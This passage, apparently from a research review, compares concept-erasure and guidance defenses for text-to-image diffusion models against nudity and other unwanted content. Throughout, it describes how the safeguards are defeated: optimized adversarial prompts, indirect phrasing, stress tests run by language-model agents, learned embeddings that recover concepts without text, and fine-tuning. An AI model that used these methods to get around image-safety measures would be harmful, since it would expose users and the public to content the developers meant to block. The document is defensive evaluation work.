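where ε is the unchanged copy's estimate for the noisy picture x_t. The bracket is the difference that the name makes to the original estimate. Subtracting it reverses the name's effect, and η sets how strongly. A negative prompt does much the same during sampling, whereas ESD builds the effect into the weights. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, point out that ESD in effect replaces the concept with a substitute that nobody has chosen.

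Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from 2024, needs no training. It edits the layers that connect words to the picture, each of which multiplies the numbers for a word by a weight matrix W. Let c be the numbers for the forbidden name, a those for a harmless replacement, and k those for each concept to protect. UCE chooses the new matrix W′ that minimizes

‖W′c − Wa‖² + Σ ‖W′k − Wk‖²

The first term makes the layer treat the forbidden name like the replacement, and the second preserves its response to the protected concepts. A computer can solve this directly, which takes about two seconds according to Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*. For any other input x, the solution works out to

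W′x = Wx + s · (Wa − Wc)

where s measures how much x overlaps with the forbidden name, after allowing for the protected concepts. If a synonym has an s near zero, the layer responds to it almost as before, so it can still call up the concept. If a harmless concept has a large s, the edit moves it toward the replacement too.

RECE, also from 2024, looks for inputs that such an edit has missed. It calculates the input for which the edited layers' output is closest to the original layers' output for c, erases that input too, and repeats.

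AdvUnlearn and STEREO use adversarial training, which searches for missed inputs by running the image model itself. Yin and colleagues describe this as alternating between two stages. The first keeps the weights θ fixed and looks for an input c_adv that still brings the concept back, by minimizing the average of

‖n − ε_θ(x_t; c_adv)‖²

Here x_t is a picture of the concept with known noise n added, so a small value means that c_adv helps the model recover that picture. The second stage keeps c_adv fixed and changes the weights to erase what c_adv produces. AdvUnlearn changes the prompt encoder, and STEREO changes the main network.

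A thorough search is slow because the average covers many noise patterns and denoising steps. Yin and colleagues compared searches that used 100, 10 or one noisy picture on models with partly erased concepts. The pictures produced from the inputs they found had average similarity scores to the concept of 26.2, 25.0 and 23.8, respectively. A faster search can therefore miss some of what remains of the concept. AdvUnlearn uses one of the faster searches and still takes about 15 hours, according to Farashah and colleagues.

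### Ordinary prompts, synonyms and optimized prompts

Even with ordinary prompts, how well erasure works depends on the concept. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used ESD to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and judged the images of objects with a CLIP-based classifier. The models still generated the erased object for 2% of gun prompts, 10% of tench prompts and 44% of church prompts.

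Phrases that refer to an erased concept indirectly can bring it back more often. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ESD to erase ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. They then tried 100 related expressions for each concept, written by a language model. A vision-language model judged the pictures, and NudeNet also checked for nudity. Airplanes appeared in 94% of the pictures, dogs in 90%, nudity in 38% and Van Gogh's style in 32%, but Superman in only 1% and Mickey Mouse in none. Superman probably came back less often than airplanes because there are fewer ways to describe him without his name.

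*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested all five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with nudity as the concept to erase. In the attack shown here, software with access to the weights optimized prompts on the model being tested. The researchers scored the images with NudeNet and a stricter judge of their own.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts, strict judge | Optimized prompts, strict judge | Ordinary prompts, NudeNet | Optimized prompts, NudeNet |
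|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 39.8% | 94.1% | 100% |
| ESD | 2.5% | 5.6% | 21.2% | 76.1% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 7.7% | 24.6% | 78.9% |
| RECE | 0.8% | 2.1% | 15.3% | 63.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0% | 0.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 25.4% |

The two adversarially trained methods were the most robust to optimized prompts under both judges, but the measured attack success rates differed greatly between the judges. ESD and UCE seem to have failed against most optimized prompts when scored by NudeNet, but to have stopped more than 90% of them when scored by the strict judge.

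The strict judge combines NudeNet's score with a vision-language model's answers to two questions. It counts a picture only if exposed anatomy is clearly recognizable, so it labels a blurred body safe. On 83 labelled pictures, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity. If it misses the same share elsewhere, the true rate for UCE under attack would be about 10%, closer to the strict judge's 7.7% than to NudeNet's 78.9%. Xiang and colleagues also used those 83 pictures to set the judge's thresholds, which probably makes it look more accurate than it is. NudeNet's false alarms included clothed people, male torsos and armor.

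Li and colleagues used NudeNet with an even broader definition that also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies. They reported that ESD failed on 37% of ordinary prompts and 71% of optimized ones.

Optimized prompts also made the model generate erased objects, which are easier to define. In the same ESD tests, run by Li and colleagues, these prompts raised the rate at which the erased object appeared from 2% to 20% for guns, from 10% to 64% for tench, and from 44% to 76% for churches.

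### Erasing more phrases, and losing related concepts

A developer can try to cover more of a concept by erasing a list of phrases instead of one name. Li and colleagues tested this with guns, using a list written by GPT-5. The success rate of optimized prompts against UCE fell from 36% to 20%, but the share of camera prompts that produced a recognizable camera also fell, from 87% to 40%. The list didn't help ESD. Optimized prompts succeeded against it 20% of the time with or without the list, and its rate for cameras fell from 68% to 60%. UCE's equation suggests that it produced fewer recognizable cameras because each added phrase may overlap with harmless concepts.

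Erasing a single name can also damage a model's ability to depict closely related concepts. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased the Chesapeake Bay retriever from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The erasure method UCE left the breed recognizable in 4% of pictures of it, but accuracy on other dog breeds fell from 100% to 49%. RECE removed the breed completely and kept 61% accuracy on the others. One version of ESD did worse than RECE on both measures, leaving the retriever recognizable in 24% of pictures and accuracy on other breeds at 50%.

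### A stress test with language-model agents

Xue and colleagues also built a team of language-model agents that plan and run their own tests. One agent proposes a way to bring back the erased concept, drawing on summaries of published research. Another criticizes the proposal if it is unoriginal, impractical or vague. After two rounds of debate, a third agent writes a program that runs the test and generates ten pictures. A judge checks the pictures, and a summary of the result is used to guide the next proposal. The agents try ten strategies for each concept, producing 100 pictures.

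The main experiment used the same ten Stable Diffusion 1.4 models as the test with indirect phrases. On average, 51% of the agents' pictures contained the erased concept. The rate was 92% for birds, 90% for Van Gogh's style, 80% for airplanes, 67% for nudity and 60% for dogs. It was lower for the styles of Andy Warhol (40%) and Pablo Picasso (25%), and for violence (20%), Mickey Mouse (20%) and Superman (17%).

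When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 for adversarial prompts, the average success rate was 12.6%. The indirect phrases averaged 37.5% and worked better than the agents for airplanes, dogs and violence. The strongest earlier method averaged 48.9% across the ten concepts, although the paper prints 45.9%. The agents' average advantage over that method was therefore small, but they did much better on the two fictional characters, where the earlier method succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time.

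Xue and colleagues say little about which kinds of request worked. In their illustrated example, one strategy brought back birds in realistic pictures and the next produced something like science textbook drawings, so the failure wasn't limited to one visual style. Because the agents had the weights and could write programs as well as prompts, the 51% doesn't measure what a person could achieve by rewording requests to a hosted model.

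The researchers also counted how many of the ten strategies produced at least one picture of the erased concept. This is an easier target, because one success in ten pictures is enough.

| Erasure method | Strategies that succeeded, average over ten concepts | Programs that ran successfully |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, 200 rounds of training | 68% | 92% |
| ESD, 500 rounds of training | 39% | 71% |
| UCE | 57% | 100% |
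| SalUn | 50% | 94% |
| MACE | 34% | 73% |

Longer training made ESD harder to break, so the main experiment probably understates how robust ESD can be. But the agents' programs also failed more often on the models with the lowest success rates, which may explain part of the difference. The results for UCE again depended heavily on the concept, since every strategy worked for nudity and none worked for Superman or Mickey Mouse.

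On SDXL, a larger model from 2023, 32.5% of strategies succeeded after 200 rounds of ESD. Each successful strategy in the default setup cost about 19 cents, so a developer could afford to run such a test before every release, and an attacker with the weights could afford it too.

### Suppressing a concept or removing it

Adversarial training makes erasure more robust to prompts, but the model may still be able to draw the concept. Xiang and colleagues tested an attack that gives the model a learned set of numbers in place of a word. The strict judge found nudity in 49.3% of cases for AdvUnlearn and 0.7% for STEREO. The rate for the unrestricted model was only 3.5%, so differences between models other than erasure evidently have a large effect on how well the attack works. Still, AdvUnlearn's result with optimized prompts would have been a poor predictor of its result under this attack.

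Without any text prompt, the researchers also recovered nudity in 39% to 48% of cases from models modified with earlier erasure methods, compared with 42% from the unrestricted model. Those methods had therefore weakened the connection between words and nudity without removing the models' ability to generate it.

The recovery method's success depends on what remains in the model's weights. If the method supplied the forbidden picture itself, it would succeed on any model, but it recovered no recognizable nudity from a model erased with VisualErase, the researchers' own method.

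For a hosted model, suppression may be enough if users can supply only text and the erasure covers the ways they might ask. Someone who downloads the weights can use other inputs and can also fine-tune the model, which often brings erased concepts back. Using human judgments to define the concept doesn't by itself prevent this. Kim, Jung and colleagues defined nudity this way, but their erasure changed only the layers that connect words to the picture, so it may also have left the model able to draw nudity.

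### TEA and the prompt encoder

Three methods from 2026 try to cover more than a concept's name. The first, TEA, changes only the prompt encoder. GPT-5.3 wrote 50 prompts for nudity and five harmless counterparts for each, so TEA uses 250 pairs and no human labels. A small classifier learns to use the encoder's output to distinguish the nudity prompts from the harmless ones, while the encoder learns to make the two groups indistinguishable. A second training goal keeps the encoder's output for the harmless prompts close to what it was before training.

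Farashah and colleagues justify this with a bound, which amounts to

R_nude ≤ R_harmless + D

For each group, R is the chance that a prompt from that group produces nudity. D is the largest gap that any classifier of a suitable kind can achieve between the share of one group it flags and the share of the other. If no such classifier can tell the groups apart, D is zero, and prompts for nudity are on average no more likely to produce it than harmless prompts. But the bound applies to an average over a fixed collection of prompts, so it gives no guarantee for a prompt that an attacker chooses.

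In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA resisted adversarial prompts well. Across three existing collections of these prompts, the average attack success rate, measured with NudeNet, was 92.6% without erasure, 43.4% for UCE, 32.6% for ESD, 1.4% for AdvUnlearn and 1.1% for TEA. TEA trains in about five seconds, compared with 15 hours for AdvUnlearn.

The success rate on one collection was 28.3% for a version that aligned only the words expressing nudity, compared with 1.2% for the version that aligned every word. The encoder spreads information about nudity to the rest of the prompt, so changing its output for only those words leaves some of that information behind.

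TEA loses some quality. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their captions, fell from 31.45 to 30.72 on everyday captions, compared with 29.17 for AdvUnlearn. When Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities together, accuracy on 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8% to 82.6%.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a newer model from 2024, TEA reduced the average success rate on adversarial prompts from 42.8% to 7.5%. The same encoders, used without further training in FLUX.1 [dev], another 2024 model, reduced the rate from 66.2% to 24.5%. Many of the remaining cases seem to be false alarms from NudeNet. With a vision-language model as the judge, the rate on the most difficult collection fell from 46.8% to 16.5%, and the rates on the other two fell below 1%.

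TEA leaves the image generator unchanged, so the generator can still draw nudity if it receives the right numerical input. Farashah and colleagues didn't test TEA against recovery without text. This method succeeded in 44.9% of cases against AdvUnlearn, which also changes only the prompt encoder, so TEA is probably vulnerable too. If the model is downloadable, users can also remove the restriction by replacing TEA's encoder.

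### Methods that learn from pictures

TICoE, the method of Li and colleagues, combines phrases with pictures. GPT-5 first writes a list of phrases for the concept, and the prompt encoder turns them into numbers e_1 to e_N. At each training step, TICoE erases a random mixture

e = w_1e_1 + … + w_Ne_N

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Training therefore covers the space between the phrases as well as the phrases themselves. It also uses 200 generated pictures of the concept, which the method examines at several scales to separate a gun, for example, from harmless objects with a similar shape.

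After concept erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.5, optimized prompts still produced guns 2% of the time, compared with 20% for ESD. Cameras remained recognizable in 92.1% of pictures, almost the same as in the unrestricted model. An earlier method that also combined phrases with pictures kept cameras recognizable in only 39.7%, so using pictures doesn't by itself prevent damage to related concepts.

The mixtures seem to have mattered more for robustness than the analysis at several scales, since optimized prompts succeeded 38% of the time without the mixtures and 16% without the analysis. The results were much weaker for nudity, where the success rate was 42% by the researchers' broad definition. The researchers tested only guns on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which is slightly newer than 1.4, and 4% of optimized prompts succeeded.

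VisualErase learns from pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without it. For nudity, it uses 109 pictures and edited versions in which software has added clothes. Let x be the original picture, x̃ the edited one and n random noise. The noisy picture is x_t = αx + σn, where α and σ depend on the denoising step, and VisualErase trains the model to estimate the noise as

n′ = (x_t − αx̃) / σ

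Subtracting this "noise" from the noisy nude picture leaves the clothed one. The training does this with the original prompt and with no prompt, and also teaches the model to treat the clothed pictures as it did before.

Training without a prompt was essential. In an experiment on erasing Van Gogh's style, training only with prompts left the style recoverable without text in 66% of cases. Training only without prompts reduced this to 2%, and using both reduced it to zero.

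For nudity, under the strict judge, no attack on VisualErase succeeded, either with optimized prompts or without text. Under NudeNet, optimized prompts succeeded 30.5% of the time against VisualErase, compared with 23.2% against AdvUnlearn and 25.4% against STEREO, so VisualErase's advantage against these prompts depends on which judge is right. Its advantage against recovery without text is clear with either judge, since even under NudeNet the success rate was 19.5% for VisualErase and over 90% for both of the others.

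The pictures matched everyday captions as well as before, but their FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ from real ones, rose from 14.0 to 15.5. Some prompts for nudity also produced a blurred patch instead of clothes. But 109 pairs changed what the model could draw without a prompt, which the name-based methods had not done. A small set of examples can evidently change a model more deeply when each one shows both what to remove and what to draw instead.

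### Which attackers and models the new methods have faced

| Method | Models tested | Prompts optimized on the erased model | Recovery without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 [dev] | Yes | No |
| TICoE | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0 | Yes | No |
| VisualErase | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes | Yes |

All three papers include attacks that adapt their prompts to the erased model, but other researchers designed these attacks before the new methods appeared. None includes an attack designed around its own defense, the kind that broke most of the language-model defenses in Nasr and colleagues' study. Xue and colleagues' agents could provide a more flexible test, but they were tested only against older erasure methods.

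None of the papers tests whether the concept returns after fine-tuning, and Farashah and colleagues leave that question to future work. VisualErase would be the most interesting to test, because it seems to have removed more of the underlying ability. Its results so far come from a model released in 2022, and newer generators differ in design and training data.

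## Guidance under attack, and tests that compare all three approaches

Yoon and colleagues didn't test their guidance against adversarial prompts, so any estimate of its resistance has to come from tests of similar methods. Researchers have tried adversarial prompts on several of these methods, and in some cases on concept erasure as well.

### Where the correction comes from

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the method of Schramowski and colleagues, takes its signal from words. At each step, leaving out a term that carries over earlier corrections, the noise estimate becomes

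ε(x_t) + s · [ε(x_t; prompt) − ε(x_t)] − s · μ · [ε(x_t; list) − ε(x_t)]

Here ε(x_t) is the estimate without a prompt, and s sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. The list contains 20 phrases, such as "violence" and "nudity". The weight μ varies across the picture and is zero wherever the prompt isn't leading toward something on the list. SLD needs no example pictures because the generator has already learned to depict what the phrases describe. It has four strength settings. The weakest waits 15 steps before correcting anything, and the strongest starts at once.

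The SFW ("safe for work") sampler, which Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025) introduced in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, takes its signal from the picture. At each step it predicts the finished picture x̂ and uses CLIP to calculate h(x̂), the similarity between that picture and an unwanted phrase. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the sampler changes the prediction to

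x̂ − γ · ∇ log h(x̂)

where γ sets the strength of the correction. Below the threshold it changes nothing, because the researchers expect the score to be unreliable for pictures that have little to do with the phrase. This is close to Yoon and colleagues' method, but the score comes from CLIP and a few words instead of human labels.

The Safe Denoiser uses example pictures. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, aim for the same distribution as Yoon and colleagues, except that every picture counts as either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Their formula starts from the fact that a diffusion model's prediction is an average of all the pictures that could lie behind the noise. If w is the probability that a safe picture lies behind it, then

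E_all = w · E_safe + (1 − w) · E_unsafe

where each E is the average over that group of pictures. Rearranging gives the prediction the sampler needs:

E_safe = E_all + [(1 − w)/w] · (E_all − E_unsafe)

The generator supplies E_all. The researchers estimate E_unsafe as an average of stored unsafe pictures, with the most weight on those closest to the current noisy picture. They can't calculate w because that would require a comparison with billions of safe training pictures, so they replace the ratio with a measure of closeness to the stored unsafe pictures, multiplied by a constant they tune.

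They stored 515 pictures for nudity, about as many as Yoon and colleagues labelled for stray text, but selected them with NudeNet rather than human judgments. They stored 3,000 for a wider range of harmful content. They apply the correction only in the early steps because applying it later spoils fine detail.

The method most similar to Yoon and colleagues' sampler is Safe Data Guidance, which Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. It works in much the same way, but uses an existing classifier in place of the reward model. The paper uses it mainly as a comparison for its own method, STG, which adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt instead of adjusting the picture.

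### Results on ordinary and adversarial prompts

Schramowski and colleagues tested SLD on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that people had shared online. The strongest setting reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 39% to 9%. They estimate that their classifiers wrongly flag about 9% of pictures, so many of the remaining failures may be harmless. In their 50-country test, the second-strongest setting reduced nudity from 35% to 9.25% on average and from over 75% to 12.0% for Japan. SLD therefore worked fairly well when one word of an ambiguous prompt changed, but these experiments didn't include adversarial prompts.

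Kim and colleagues did include them. Their table shows how often NudeNet detected nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images for three existing collections of adversarial prompts. SAFREE, another method that doesn't change the model's weights, removes the parts of the prompt's numerical representation that lie close to a list of unwanted concepts.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
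|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
| SLD and Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| SAFREE and Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% |
| ESD (erasure) | 45.6% | 42.2% | 62.8% |
| RECE (erasure) | 17.7% | 28.4% | 65.1% |

SLD hardly helped against MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts avoid explicit words for nudity. Adding the Safe Denoiser nearly halved the failures on these prompts, which suggests that example pictures can help block nudity that a list of phrases misses. But NudeNet both selected the 515 examples and scored the results, so part of the gain may apply only to nudity that NudeNet detects.

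Carvajal Reyes and colleagues report no attack success rates. On ordinary I2P prompts, their best version reduced detected nudity from 15.9% to 5.3%, while ESD reduced it to 4.0%. A version that used the concepts from Stable Diffusion's own image checker reduced nudity to 6.6%, but a broader classifier flagged more pictures as inappropriate, up from 30.8% to 35.9%. The researchers suspect that the correction made some pictures look disturbing by lowering their quality.

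Na and colleagues report that Safe Data Guidance performed well on adversarial prompts for both nudity and violence, though less well than STG. This is encouraging for Yoon and colleagues' approach, but the classifiers in this test had learned from far more than a few hundred labels. For nudity, NudeNet was also used both to guide image generation and as the main tool for scoring the results. On everyday captions, Safe Data Guidance produced images that matched the captions less well than those of any other method compared, with a CLIP score of 29.97, against 31.96 for the unrestricted model.

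The tests on violence are more independent because CLIP guided the pictures and GPT-4o judged them. STG raised the share of safe pictures on 250 adversarial prompts from 11% to 70% for FLUX and from 4% to 77% for SDXL. At these settings, at least a fifth of the prompts still produced unsafe pictures.

### What changes when the signal comes from the picture

Yoon and colleagues' reward model receives only the picture, not the prompt. If two prompts make the generator produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, the guided results will also be the same. Rewording a request therefore doesn't help an attacker unless it changes the pictures, whereas a trained refusal or a prompt filter has to recognize each new wording. This follows from the formula, but Yoon and colleagues couldn't test it on Stable Diffusion because they used only one prompt there.

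A new prompt can still help an attacker by making malign pictures more common, as fine-tuning can. If a prompt produced them 99% of the time and guidance still divided the odds by about 25, as it did for stray text, about 80% of the guided pictures would be malign. Guidance only changes how likely each of the generator's pictures is, so it can't help when a prompt leads to no benign ones. The 80% figure is also an inference, because the factor could be quite different for another prompt.

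An attacker could also look for malign pictures unlike the labelled ones. Measurements from ordinary use give some evidence of this weakness. Yoon and colleagues got better results when they labelled the faces that earlier reward models had missed, and Kim and colleagues found that the Safe Denoiser improved as they stored more unsafe pictures. The Safe Denoiser has this weakness because its formula gives almost no correction to an unsafe picture that is far from every stored example. For both methods, it is unknown how easily someone could find such pictures by searching for prompts.

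Scores in the early steps may be unreliable because the predicted picture is still a blurry average of many possibilities. But the early steps also determine the composition, so a late correction may have to undo much of the picture. Most SLD settings skip the first steps, while the Safe Denoiser works only in them. We can only infer whether an attacker could find prompts that exploit early mistakes.

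The reward model may also give a high score to a picture that still shows the forbidden content, and guidance pushes pictures toward high scores even when the scores are wrong. In a simple two-dimensional simulation, Na and colleagues found that a score that ranked every point correctly but had the wrong shape pulled Safe Data Guidance away from the true safe distribution. A reward model trained on a few hundred labels could easily have this fault.

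The problem was evidently limited in ordinary use, because people still found far fewer malign pictures after guidance. An attacker who can only type prompts can't adjust individual pixels the way Qu and colleagues did when they tested classifiers, and would have to find a prompt whose pictures the reward model misjudges. Yoon and colleagues' guidance failed to stop some malign pictures, so such mistakes do happen, but their results don't show how hard it is to cause them on purpose.

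### Guidance and erasure in the same test

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared guidance and erasure on the same 1,372 adversarial prompts for nudity, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. A vision-language model labeled each picture as safe, partially nude, fully nude, or no longer showing a recognizable person. Its labels matched human judgments on 93% of 43 sexual pictures.

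The comparison includes the researchers' own guidance method, EBSG. EBSG uses groups of unwanted phrases and example pictures, each paired with safe alternatives, such as "clothed person" for "naked body". When a picture starts moving toward the unwanted concept, it finds the affected regions and steers each one toward its alternative.

The prompts came from four existing collections, and the first two percentage columns are averages that weight each collection equally. FID here measures how much a method changes the model's pictures for everyday captions, so lower is better.

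| Method | Type | Full nudity | No recognizable person | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 1.9% | – |
| RECE | Erasure | 4.8% | 21.7% | 10.33 |
| EBSG | Guidance | 5.5% | 0.8% | 6.31 |
| SDD | Erasure | 13.2% | 3.6% | 4.73 |
| SAFREE | Guidance | 14.4% | 6.3% | 8.96 |
| SAFREE and Safe Denoiser | Guidance | 16.3% | 4.8% | 7.44 |
| ESD | Erasure | 19.5% | 5.4% | 4.91 |
| SLD, strongest setting | Guidance | 27.5% | 7.3% | 18.46 |
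| Unified Concept Editing | Erasure | 49.1% | 1.6% | 11.45 |

Neither approach is consistently better. RECE let through the least nudity, but often by ruining the picture, as it did with 45.6% of the Ring-A-Bell pictures. EBSG did nearly as well without this problem. On MMA-Diffusion, the largest collection, EBSG had a small lead, failing on 15.4% of prompts, against 16.4% for both RECE and SDD. As in the fine-tuning tests, SDD used self-distillation without human labels. At its weakest setting, SLD did worse than the unrestricted model, producing full nudity for 73.4% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts, compared with 50.6%.

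The Safe Denoiser's advantage disappeared in this test. On MMA-Diffusion, adding it to SAFREE raised full nudity from 20.2% to 23.7%, whereas in Kim and colleagues' test the same addition lowered the failure rate from 60.1% to 46.9%. The tests used different judges and samplers, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Kil and colleagues warn that classifiers such as NudeNet often count ruined pictures as safe, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because adding the Safe Denoiser slightly reduced the number of pictures without a recognizable person.

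The comparison also omits some of the stronger erasure methods. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports attack success rates on Ring-A-Bell of 45.7% for ESD, 1.4% for Receler and 0.2% for ACE. The best erasure methods may therefore be at least as robust as EBSG, although a method with a low attack success rate could still ruin pictures. ESD's rate on Ring-A-Bell was only 13.9% under Kil and colleagues' judge, so combining figures from different papers to rank methods would be a mistake.

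All four collections are fixed, so none of their prompts were designed to defeat EBSG. EBSG also did less well on other kinds of harm. Kil and colleagues took 60 I2P prompts for each of seven categories and counted the pictures that were relevant and no more than partly harmful. The average share was 35.0% without a restriction, 57.6% for SAFREE with the Safe Denoiser, and 73.6% for EBSG, though EBSG reached only 46.7% for illegal activity.

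Two changes to EBSG help test the reasoning about pictures and timing. Without the example pictures, its average fell from 73.6% to 65.0%, and for self-harm it fell from 58.3% to 35.0%. Prompts about self-harm often avoid explicit words, so this fits the idea that pictures help when words aren't enough. When EBSG applied its correction at every step instead of waiting for signs of the concept, the average fell to 63.8%, so correcting more often isn't always safer.

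The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model, with prompts that describe harmful scenes through metaphors. The share of acceptable pictures was 26.0% without a restriction, 37.8% with RECE and 51.0% with EBSG, so about half the pictures were still unacceptable even with the best method.

Kil and colleagues didn't test filters, so the ranking covers only guidance and erasure. A fair comparison with a filter would have to fix the filter's threshold and count the harmless requests it blocks. Guidance and erasure seldom block anything outright, so the equivalent measure for them is how much they damage harmless pictures. ESD and SDD changed everyday pictures the least, and SLD changed them the most.

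### Whether layers fail together

A developer could combine these approaches so that one might catch what another misses. Kim and colleagues' results for MMA-Diffusion provide a rough test of this. SAFREE alone reduced nudity from 96.2% to 60.1%, and the Safe Denoiser alone reduced it to 63.3%. If each method had removed the same proportion of failures in combination as it did alone, about 40% would have remained. The combination reduced nudity to 46.9%, so it worked better than either method alone, but the two tended to fail on the same prompts.

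Combining erasure with guidance from words can work much less well. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) started with DUO, an erasure method that learns from paired pictures. They added SLD or SAFREE to four versions of the erased model and tested them on 95 adversarial prompts for nudity. The table shows the attack success rate, with the most strongly erased model first.

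| Erasure alone | With SLD | With SAFREE | With SLD and a learned concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| 7.4% | 6.3% | 15.8% | 2.1% |
| 28.4% | 28.4% | 31.6% | 1.1% |
| 55.8% | 51.6% | 43.2% | 6.3% |

SLD made no difference to the third model, and SAFREE made the second and third worse. The SLD formula suggests why. After erasure, the model responds to "nudity" much as it does to an empty prompt, so ε(x_t; list) − ε(x_t) is close to zero and SLD has little to subtract. The model can still draw nudity when prompted with other words.

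For the last column, Shin and colleagues replaced the phrases with a set of numbers learned from unsafe pictures, similar to Kim, Jung and colleagues' token. For nudity, this required 77 pictures and about 15 minutes of computing per model. NudeNet selected the pictures, but a person could label 77 in a few minutes. A small number of examples may therefore be most useful for finding what erasure has left behind. But the change also made pictures less similar to the original model's. The third model's similarity score fell from 0.77 to 0.63, where 1 means identical.

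Guidance and an output filter would probably also fail on the same pictures if they used the same reward model. A malign picture that the reward model scores as benign would get no useful correction from guidance and would then pass the filter. Separate classifiers trained on different pictures should share fewer mistakes, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Shin and colleagues tested a filter together with guidance.

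### Cost and overall comparison

Guidance adds computation to every picture, while erasure and trained refusals add none after training, an advantage that Farashah and colleagues point out for erasure. The added time varies widely. In Kim and colleagues' test, the Safe Denoiser added 0.02 seconds to a picture that otherwise took 3.18. Na and colleagues needed 15.8 seconds for four pictures without a restriction, 22.7 with SLD and between 23.9 and 50.8 with STG at full precision. STG also raised memory use from 8 to 45 gigabytes, or 23 at half precision.

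The table below combines these results with the earlier evidence on refusals, filters, erasure and fine-tuning. The fine-tuning column covers the case where the host keeps guidance and filters running.

| Approach | Human labels needed | Resistance to rewording | Resistance to prompt search | Resistance to fine-tuning | Running cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from labelled pictures | 60 to about 900 | Probably good if the pictures stay similar | Unknown | The reward model is unaffected but may have more to stop | High, about four times the usual steps | Good for ordinary use, indirect for attacks |
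| Guidance from phrases or unlabelled examples | Usually none | Moderate | Poor to good on fixed prompts, little known about adaptive attacks | Uncertain if the signal comes from the model itself | From under 1% extra to about three times the usual time | Several tests, with conflicting results for the Safe Denoiser |
| Filter | Few or none if it builds on a pretrained classifier | Good for familiar kinds of request | Poor for simple checkers, much better for Anthropic's large systems | Good for a separate filter | Usually low | Strong for large, narrow filters, weak for small ones |
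| Trained refusal | Few, since models write most examples | Often poor | Poor | Poor | None | Strong for widely used models, weak for small datasets |
| Concept erasure | Usually none, 650 in one experiment | Varies with the concept | Poor for simple methods, better after adversarial training | Often poor | None | Many tests, mostly on old versions of Stable Diffusion |
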